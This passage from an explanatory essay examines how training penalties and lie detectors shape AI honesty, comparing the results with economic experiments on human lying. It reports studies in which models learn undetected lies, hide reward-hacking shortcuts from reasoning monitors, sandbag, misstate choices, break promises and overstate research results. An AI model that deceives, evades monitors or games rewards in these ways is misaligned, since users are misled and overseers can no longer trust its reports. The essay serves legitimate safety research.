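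In this variant, policies became honest only when the true positive rate exceeded about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard reward model. A grader that learned the labellers' preferences more accurately made the policy less honest, because those preferences favoured undetected lies.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that the change from 55% to 35% can explain such a large change in lying by itself. KL regularization may supply the rest. In theory, a policy that maximizes its reward minus β times the KL term has odds of lying equal to the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(gain/β), where the gain is how much higher the reward model scores the lie than the truth. Suppose the reference model lies 5% of the time and β is 0.1:

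| Gain from lying, as the reward model scores it | Replies that are lies |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2% |
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.3 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 89% |

A fairly small change in the gain is enough to switch the policy from mostly honest to mostly deceptive. A larger β would make the switch more gradual. At β = 0.5, for example, a gain of 0.5 would raise the share of lies only to 13%. (GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of replies, so the formula describes the pattern and not the actual percentages.)

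The experiments show the same dependence on β. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of replies were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. With a detector that caught about 90%, β mattered much less, presumably because the reward model gave lies little extra reward. KL regularization helped because the reference model was mostly honest. If the reference model had often lied, a high β would have preserved its lies.

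Changing β made no significant difference to the policies trained off-policy, which behaved more like the random liar in the deterrence calculation. With a detector that catches 82% of lies, labellers prefer the lie in 0.18 × 73% + 0.82 × 12% of pairs, or about 23%. The off-policy model in the table above lied 15% of the time. Cundy and Gleave suggest that it learned how often labellers prefer lies in general, but not which lies the detector misses.

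Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that, for coding tasks where the detector's penalty is part of the reward, a strong enough penalty combined with strong enough KL regularization can produce honest policies.

### Larger models and unfamiliar lies

Larger models could make this kind of training safer, because their activations may reveal lies more clearly, or riskier, because a larger reward model may need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the on-policy experiment on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and on Qwen models with up to 32 billion. They adjusted β during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model.

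Undetected lies fell from 34% of replies for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest when the detector caught 99% of the lies in the dataset. The decline with model size was statistically robust for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and for Qwen when it caught at least 90%.

The detector caught 99% of the dataset's lies, but that rate may not hold for the policy's lies, which is one reason 14% of replies could be undetected lies. Another is that Hollinsworth and colleagues counted undetected lies with a stricter threshold for flagging a reply than the one they used in training, so that they could compare all the policies on the same scale. In the 2025 experiments, the stricter threshold caught only about 80% of the dataset's lies, so some of the 14% might have been flagged at the training threshold.

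Detectors improved with model size. Cundy and Gleave measured how often a detector gave a random true reply a higher lie score than a random lie, and found rates of 1.9% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.7% for the 8-billion model and 0.5% for the 70-billion model. But when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models also became better at scoring undetected lies above the truth, which pushes the model being trained towards lying.

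Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in honesty to the reference models, because the larger ones already lied less before on-policy training. In most of their experiment sets, they couldn't distinguish the effect of the reference model's own lying from that of the reward model's preference for lies. The fall from 34% to 14% therefore doesn't show how much better the penalty itself works on larger models.

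Detectors were less reliable on unfamiliar data. Hollinsworth and colleagues built some detectors from MASK, a separate set of 1,000 examples in which prompts pressure a model to state falsehoods, and used them to label DolusChat. The resulting policies were nearly as honest as before, especially with larger models and high true positive rates. But to catch 90% of lies, the Qwen detectors had to flag more than 30% of true replies. Similarly, at high true positive rates, a detector built from other models' replies flagged more than half of the true replies that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had written itself.

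False alarms of this kind don't reduce the reward for honesty in the main design, because the costly labellers recognise true replies, but they use up labelling time that the detector was supposed to save. A cheaper design drops the costly labellers and gives every flagged reply −1, true or false. If the detector flags a share f of true replies, true replies earn an average reward of 1 − 2f. Even with f = 0.5 and a true positive rate of 99%, true replies average 0 and random lies average −0.97.

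Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the cheaper design worked about as well as the main one when the detector caught at least 90% of lies, with undetected lies in roughly 10–20% of replies. It also worked with a MASK detector that flagged up to about half of the true replies. But in Cundy and Gleave's earlier, preliminary runs, deception rose again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies and often flagged true replies.

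All these experiments use lies that contradict facts in the prompt. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested whether detectors also work on lies that a model learned in training. They first prompted 31 models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia the models knew. All four detectors did better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the belief.

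On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 to between 0.50 and 0.65. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies flagged and the share of true answers passed, so guessing would score 0.50. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. Nobody had trained the 13 models against a detector, so the drop doesn't come from learned evasion, and a detector's accuracy can fall just because the lies have a different origin.

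Cooney and colleagues also re-ran an earlier experiment whose detector had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of true replies. After they corrected the method for setting the threshold, the detector caught 73%. In Cundy and Gleave's on-policy experiments, a detector that catches 96% of lies leads to a mostly honest policy, while one that catches 73% is close to the point where most replies become lies. The comparison is loose because the re-run experiment's data differ from DolusChat.

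### When the penalty falls on admissions

A badly placed penalty can discourage honesty. Developers often want to discourage reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that doesn't do what they intended. If they penalize the model for mentioning the shortcut, it can avoid the penalty by not mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on shortcuts affected the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

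If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for words about hacking would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end of training as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run.

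When a model doesn't mention a shortcut it took, the omission resembles withholding in a disclosure game, though it isn't a lie in Sobel's sense. A careful receiver would infer something unfavorable from the silence, but a grader that penalizes only what it reads does not, so the model has no incentive to disclose the shortcut.

OpenAI has tried the opposite approach of rewarding admissions. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers the user as usual, then writes a confession that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did so. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that admits to cheating on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating.

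In Kartik's model, this removes the sender's bias instead of raising the cost of lying. A model gains nothing from making its main answer look better in the confession, so even a weak grader may be enough. If the confession's grader accepts an honest admission with probability a and a false denial with probability d, admitting the shortcut is the better choice whenever a is larger than d. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a grader that accepts false denials half the time. They expect it to accept honest admissions more often, because a model that cheated can usually point to the evidence.

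This argument depends on keeping the two rewards separate. Suppose a is 0.9, d is 0.5 and an accepted confession earns 1. If the developer also deducted F from the main reward for every admitted shortcut, any F above 0.4 would make denial the better choice. The confession would then face the same pressure as the reasoning in Google's run.

OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on both how often the model misbehaved and how honest it was. For example, if it misbehaved in half the cases, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its misbehaviour.

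A second experiment used a deliberately weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. During training, the model learned to get high scores for answers that broke the rule, so the grader became less accurate about the answers. The model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted to nearly all of its failures.

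Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to say plainly that it had failed to meet an objective. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to underperform on purpose. In most of those cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a high score.

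Most of the failures to confess in OpenAI's original experiments came from confusion, such as the model not noticing a mistake. The resulting statements are false but aren't lies, and a reward for honesty can't remove them. Confessions also don't make the main answer more honest, so a user who reads only that answer can still be misled. The method helps only if someone asks for the confession and acts on it.

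### What lie-or-truth scores miss

The lie-detector experiments show that penalizing detected lies changes the outcome of training, sometimes greatly. They don't test Kartik's main prediction, which concerns the size of exaggeration, because they count each reply as either a lie or the truth. Some lies in DolusChat are exaggerations. In one, an assistant on a struggling project reports groundbreaking progress, but the score would be the same if it had overstated the progress only slightly, as long as the judge still counted the reply as a lie.

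Counting lies can miss the whole effect of a penalty. In the fixed-grader example, where reward rises by 1 for each unit claimed, raising k from 5 to 50 cuts the typical exaggeration from ten points to one. Almost every model still reports a false number, so the share of lies hardly changes.

A flat penalty can produce the opposite error. With the same grader, raising the expected penalty from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the share of models that lie from 80% to 50%. But the average lie grows from 60 to 75 points, because every liar claims 100% and only the models with the worst code still lie.

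The abrupt switch under on-policy training resembles the all-or-nothing response that a flat penalty should produce. But the resemblance is weak evidence for that theory, because a reward model that learns to recognise undetected lies would also produce a switch.

A direct test would have a model report a number. The model would see a test log with a pass rate that the researchers set at random, and report the rate as a percentage. Its reward would rise by 1 for each unit claimed, minus a penalty. The researchers would train separate copies with different penalties and measure the gap between each claim and the log. For a model with a 60% pass rate, the earlier formulas predict these claims:

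| Expected penalty | Claim under a weaker penalty | Claim under a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, k(m − t)² | 70% (k = 5) | 65% (k = 10) |
| Proportional, c × the gap | 100% (c = 0.9) | 60% (c = 1.1) |
| Flat, F for any lie | 100% (F = 0.3) | 60% (F = 0.5) |

Only the squared penalty should make the exaggeration halve when the penalty doubles. Damani and colleagues' calibration experiment also measured a gap in points, but its reward gave the model no reason to overstate its confidence. A copy of the model with no reward for higher claims would still be a useful control here, because any gap in its reports would come from misreading the log.

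KL regularization could easily hide the result. Suppose the reference model's claims scatter around the true rate in a normal distribution with variance v. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the formula for the KL term then gives an average exaggeration of

g/(2k + β/v),

where g is the reward for each unit claimed. The KL term therefore acts as an extra lying cost of intensity β/(2v). If the reference model's claims have a standard deviation of five points and β is 0.1, that extra intensity is 20. Exaggeration would be 2.5 points with no penalty at all and 2 points at k = 5, so the penalty would seem to do almost nothing. At β = 0.001, exaggeration would be 9.6 points at k = 5 and 4.9 at k = 10, close to the predicted halving. The researchers would need to vary β as well as k, and to measure how honest and how variable the reference model is.

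They would also need a lot of training data. At k = 5, a model that adds eight points instead of ten loses only 0.002 in reward, so training may stop well before claims reach their predicted values. The trend across several values of k would be more informative than any single gap.

The last step would be to change how the checker catches lies. One group of models would face random audits that compare reports exactly with the log. Another would face a learned detector, with the same average penalty for lies of each size. If doubling the penalty halves exaggeration under the audits but not under the detector, the second group has probably learned which false reports the detector misses.

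## Do people and language models hold back from lying when no penalty applies?

A developer penalizes lies during training, but a model makes most of its claims after deployment, when nobody is adjusting its weights. If it overstates a pass rate then, it loses no reward. The penalty therefore helps users only if training has made the model habitually honest.

Training might only deter a model from lying, so that it learns which false claims a checker can catch and is honest only about those. Or it might give the model a disposition to be honest in general, including about claims that nobody can check. A developer who looks only at checkable claims can't tell which of these has happened.

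Suppose the fixed grader from earlier adds 1 to the reward for each unit claimed, k is 5, and the developer can check the claims in only half the training prompts. A model that recognises which prompts are checkable scores best by exaggerating by 10 percentage points on those and claiming 100% on the rest. A model that can't tell them apart faces half the penalty on average, so it scores best by exaggerating by 20 points on all of them. Raising k makes the second model more honest on every prompt, but makes the first more honest only on the checkable ones.

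Experiments in which nobody can catch a lie are therefore the most informative. Pure deterrence predicts that speakers will tell whichever lie pays best.

### Private die rolls

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi devised the standard test for people in 2013. Participants roll a die in private and report the number, which determines their pay. In the original version, reporting a 1 to 5 paid that many Swiss francs and reporting a 6 paid nothing. The experimenter never sees the roll but knows that each number should come up about 17% of the time.

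Reporting a 5 earned the most, and 35% of participants did so. Another 27% reported a 4, and about 6% reported a 6. Since one person in six rolls a 6, and nobody gains by falsely reporting one, that 6% implies that about 39% of participants would report honestly whatever they rolled.

In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They scored the reports on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn on average and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the best outcome. The average was 0.23, so people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the best report pays $1 and the worst pays nothing, an honest group would earn about 50 cents each, and a score of 0.23 corresponds to about 62 cents each.

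Higher stakes barely changed what participants reported. The most a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the average report by less than 0.01 in either direction. People who reported repeatedly didn't lie more over time, either.

The die-roll results don't fit well with a lying cost that has a fixed value in money. If that cost rises with the square of the exaggeration, doubling the payment for each unit claimed should double the exaggeration. If the cost is the same for any lie, more people should lie as the gain rises. The results fit better if the discomfort of lying grows with the gain. A language model's habit of honesty may not strengthen in the same way.

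### The shape of people's lying cost

A flat cost of lying can't by itself explain the reports of 4, because it would lead every liar to claim 5. In experiments with six outcomes, Abeler and colleagues found that people reported the second-best outcome more often than chance in almost all treatments.

A squared cost does explain them, provided that people differ in k. With payoffs one franc apart, the first franc of exaggeration adds k to the cost, the second adds 3k and the third 5k. A person with k above 1 is honest, one with k between 1/3 and 1 exaggerates by one franc, and one with k below 1/9 will claim the maximum after any roll. (The smallest possible lie here is a whole franc. On a finer scale, the same people would all exaggerate a little.)

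But no lying cost that depends only on the claim and the truth can explain the results of two further tests that Abeler and colleagues ran with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn with two outcomes, and the researchers raised the share of high-paying draws from 10% to 60%. The share of people who falsely reported the high-paying outcome rose by almost 30 percentage points, although the lie and the gain from it stayed the same. In the other, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see who had lied. People over-reported significantly less, even though lying still carried no penalty.

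A wish to look honest explains both results. Anyone who reports a high draw looks like a liar when high draws are rare, but a false report is hard to tell from an honest one when they are common.

A small example reproduces the size of the effect. Suppose lying gains 1 and has a fixed cost that varies evenly across people from 0 to 1.5. Suppose also that anyone who reports the high outcome loses an amount equal to the chance that such a report is a lie. If 10% of draws are high, 22% of people with a low draw lie, which makes two in three high reports false. If 60% are high, half of those with a low draw lie, but only one high report in four is false. Without the concern for appearances, 67% would lie in both cases. (These costs are invented, though Abeler and colleagues calibrate a model of the same form and find that it reproduces their data.)

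The wish to look honest doesn't by itself explain why people hold back from lying. Theoretical models with only that motive often predict that everyone will make the same report, which never happens in the data. Abeler and colleagues formalised many explanations, and the only two that passed all their tests combine a preference for being honest with a preference for seeming honest. In a 2018 experiment by Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, partial lies became more common when the experimenter couldn't see the true number, which also suggests that both motives matter.

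People's reluctance to lie is partly a disposition and partly something closer to deterrence. The fixed part of the lying cost reflects the disposition, since it applies even if nobody could suspect a lie. The deterrent part is a concern for appearances, which depends on what an audience can infer and does little to discourage a false claim that sounds plausible.

### Lies that cost someone else money

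In a die-roll study, the money gained by lying usually comes from the experimenter, and no listener acts on the lie. In Gneezy's 2005 deception game, a lie can cost another player money. The first player sees what each of two options would pay both players, then tells the second player, truthfully or not, which option would pay the second player more. The second player chooses an option knowing only the message. Gneezy also had a separate group choose between the same payoffs directly, so they didn't need to lie to get the one they wanted.

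| Gain from lying | Loss to the other player | Lied | Took the selfish payoff when choosing directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

In every row, fewer people were willing to lie for the money than to take it without lying. The difference, between 25 and 38 percentage points, is a fair measure of the share of people who held back because they would have had to lie. Senders had good reason to expect a lie to work, because 78% of receivers followed the message.

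People also lied less when the lie did more harm. Kartik's cost depends only on the claim and the truth, so it can't explain this. But the group that chose directly responded to harm in the same way, so ordinary concern for the other player may be enough to explain it. The game offers only one possible lie, so it can't distinguish a flat cost from a convex one. Unlike in the die-roll studies, people lied much more often when they had more to gain.

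In 2006, Cai and Wang tested cheap-talk theory by having people play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. Senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as the theory predicts. But at each level of conflict they conveyed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they should have.

Any of the lying costs above could make senders this informative, and so could limited reasoning. A sender who expects the receiver to believe every claim has no reason to be vague, and does best by claiming the truth plus the bias. Cai and Wang considered explanations of this kind, which describe language models very well.

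### Language models in Crawford and Sobel's game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) placed eight language models in the sender's role. Each prompt gave the model the true state (a number between 0 and 1), the bias b and both players' payoffs, and asked for one short message. The researchers repeated this for 200 states at each bias. A statistical program played the receiver. It learned how each model's messages related to the truth, then estimated the state from each message.

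Their main measure is the share of the information about the state that a receiver could recover from the message, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
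| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Models therefore reveal between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the theory allows, but their reports weren't truthful when the bias, b, was positive. Every model reported the exact state when b was zero and added b to it otherwise. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers fell within 0.002 of the true state plus b, and at larger biases the fitted line still had a slope of one and an offset equal to b.

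A sender does this when it expects the receiver to believe it and has no lying cost. Against a trusting receiver, a sender in Kartik's model exaggerates by b/(1 + k). With b = 0.12, even a weak cost of k = 0.1 would reduce the exaggeration from 12 points to about 11, and k = 1 would reduce it to 6.

An exaggeration of b also fits Kartik's equilibrium with a careful receiver if k happens to equal 1. That seems less likely. All the models would need the same k, and senders with the lowest true states should then exaggerate less than the rest. At b = 0.12, for example, a sender with a true state of 0.013 would claim 0.06 rather than 0.133.

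Most of the messages were bare numbers, so a sender that wrote "0.72" may have meant "choose 0.72" rather than "the state is 0.72". Such a recommendation is biased but isn't a lie in Sobel's sense. A prompt that asked specifically for the value of the state would settle which meaning was intended.

Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff and others told it that accurate and honest communication was important, but this made a negligible difference to how much information the messages conveyed. At b = 0.01, a third of the messages came from prompts that stressed honesty, so nearly all of those messages must have included the bias too.

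None of the eight models played the equilibrium without a hint, but some could describe it when told how many intervals it has. Given that hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84–99% of its messages, depending on the bias. GPT-5.5 did so in 65–80%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 27–64% and Kimi-K3 in 20–45%. The four models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) never did.

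The models had no reason to be vague, because the statistical receiver learns to subtract the bias. This leaves the sender with a loss of b², or 0.0144 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.0496 under the equilibrium intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore say their results don't show what models would do when vagueness would benefit the sender. If the receiver takes the number at face value, exaggeration does benefit the sender, who loses nothing, while the user bears the loss of 0.0144.

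### Misstating a private choice

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tests whether models lie about their own moves in a game. The main game is Matching Pennies. The model privately picks A or B and sends the other player a message in its own words, and then the other player picks. The model earns 20 points if the picks match, and the other player earns 20 if they don't. The prompt tells the model to earn as many points as possible but never mentions deception. Human and machine raters recorded how often the message named the option the model hadn't picked.

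If the opponent believes the message, the sender loses the points by telling the truth and wins them by lying. Because the players' interests are completely opposed, messages can't carry information in equilibrium. A model that always names an option would therefore lie half the time.

Taylor and Bergen ran 18 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, through 144 trials in each condition. Every model misstated its choice in at least one condition. The highest lying rates in Matching Pennies were around 50%, the equilibrium prediction, and many models lied less often.

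| Change to Matching Pennies | Models that lied significantly less |
|---|---|
| All payoffs set to zero | 11 of 18 |
| Both players can get the top payoff | 4 of 18 |
| The other player picks before the message | 11 of 18 |
| Prompt adds that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 |

Setting the payoffs to zero, or sending the message too late to matter, removes any gain from lying. Cheap-talk theory then makes no prediction, because the sender is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. With even a tiny lying cost, the sender should tell the truth. The drop in lying in 11 models is therefore some evidence of a weak preference for the truth, although a model may also just tend to repeat what it wrote a moment earlier. The effect of the payoffs remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests in only four models.

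In the version where both players can do well by choosing A, models often picked the safer B and then sent a message naming A. They did this in 244 trials, and picked A but named B in 66.

A low rate of lying is weak evidence of honesty, because a model may fail to identify when a lie would be advantageous. Models that scored higher on two reasoning tests adjusted their lying more to the situation, and most of the statistically significant correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lied substantially more in Matching Pennies than the version without extended reasoning, though Taylor and Bergen caution that reasoning models also differ in how much other training they received. Still, if a model is honest only because it misses opportunities to lie, that honesty will probably fade as models improve.

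### Breaking a public promise

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models would keep a promise. In each of six games for groups of three to five, they told the model in the prompt which action it had publicly announced and what the others had announced, then asked what it would actually do. The models broke the promise in 56.6% of cases on average.

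That average is hard to interpret without knowing how often a player who ignored promises would break them. The Public Goods game gives a clean comparison. Each player has five tokens and chooses how many to put in a shared pool, which grows by half and is then split equally. With three players, each token in the pool returns only half a token to its giver, so the selfish choice is always to give nothing. The assigned promises are spread evenly from zero to five tokens, so a player who always gives nothing breaks five promises in six, or 83%.

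| Model | Promises broken, all games | Promises broken, Public Goods with three players |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 0% |

Four of the nine models match the selfish prediction, so their promises seem not to have affected what they did. The others gave up some of the money they could have kept. Qwen3-30B kept every promise in this game but broke every one in another, where players decide whether to go to a bar that may be overcrowded. It may often just copy the announced number.

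Models broke their promises in 73% of cases where they would gain without hurting the group, but in only 38% of cases where they would gain and the group would be hurt. This resembles Gneezy's finding that people lie less when the lie does more harm. However, part of the difference arises because the games differ in which of these opportunities they offer. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, where breaking a promise for gain always harms the other diners, GPT-5 did so at every opportunity.

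Shi and colleagues used a second model, GPT-5.1, to rate how far the written reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises acknowledged the breach. Most of the reasoning showed little or no awareness of it. They take this as a sign of unreflective payoff-seeking rather than deliberate deceit, but note that the written reasoning may omit some of what influenced the choice. A monitor that searches the reasoning for talk of deception would miss most of these cases.

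### Do these games measure honesty?

One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shi and colleagues told the model to maximise its payout, and Taylor and Bergen told theirs to maximise its own points. A model that bluffs in such a game may be no more dishonest than a poker player. It may also have learned from textbooks how players in these games behave.

Taylor and Bergen argue that strict memorisation is unlikely because few texts describe 2×2 games with free-form messages. They accept that a model might recognise the kind of game and adopt a deceptive persona, but reply that the result is the same whatever the mechanism. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that models added their bias even when a neutral prompt stated only the payoffs. They concede that the formula for the equilibrium intervals is probably in the training data, so naming the right interval doesn't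 prove that a model derived it.

Shi and colleagues chose the promises for the models, which raises a separate problem. Assigning promises gives every model the same opportunities, and the researchers argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. That inference could be wrong, because many people would feel less bound by a promise that someone else made in their name, and a model that could choose its own announcement might announce what it meant to do.

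The rewards are also imaginary. Abeler and colleagues excluded studies with hypothetical payments from their analysis, and that standard would also rule out all of these language-model experiments. A model gains nothing from 20 points that exist only in a prompt, so we can't tell from its choices how much reward it would give up to avoid a lie.

Taylor and Bergen's reply is therefore good enough for a case such as a company telling its sales assistant to maximise purchases. That instruction puts the assistant in much the same position as these prompts do, and the results suggest that a general preference for honesty won't reliably hold up against it. The reply doesn't extend to a model that a user has simply asked for an accurate test report, because the results are much weaker evidence about that case.

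These games also can't show whether a model that lies freely has learned that nobody checks such claims or has no preference for honesty. Abeler and colleagues' computerised draw suggests a way to tell. Researchers could give a model the same test log in two prompts, tell it in only one of them that someone will compare its report with the log, and measure how much it exaggerates in each. A model deterred by the comparison would exaggerate more when it doesn't expect one.

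### Research results that are expensive to check

Overstatement also occurs outside games, in work where readers can't easily verify the claims. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts reached only 15% of the human method's gain. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", indicates that AI also overstates such results.

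Nobody told these agents to win points from an opponent, so role-play is a weaker explanation here. Deterrence would also predict overstatement. A reader can check a pass rate in minutes by rerunning the tests, but checking a new training method means repeating expensive experiments. If graders in training rewarded impressive write-ups and rarely reran the work, an overstated claim would have scored well at little risk.

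The same overstatement could come from an honest mistake. Suppose an agent tries 20 variants of a method, none of which makes any difference, and chance gives the scores a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will seem to beat an accurately measured baseline by about 1.9 points. An agent that reports this as an improvement has misunderstood its own data, as human researchers often do, but it hasn't lied in Sobel's sense. Rerunning the winning variant would expose the error, and a reviewer could check the agent's logs to see whether it had already rerun the variant and left out the disappointing result.
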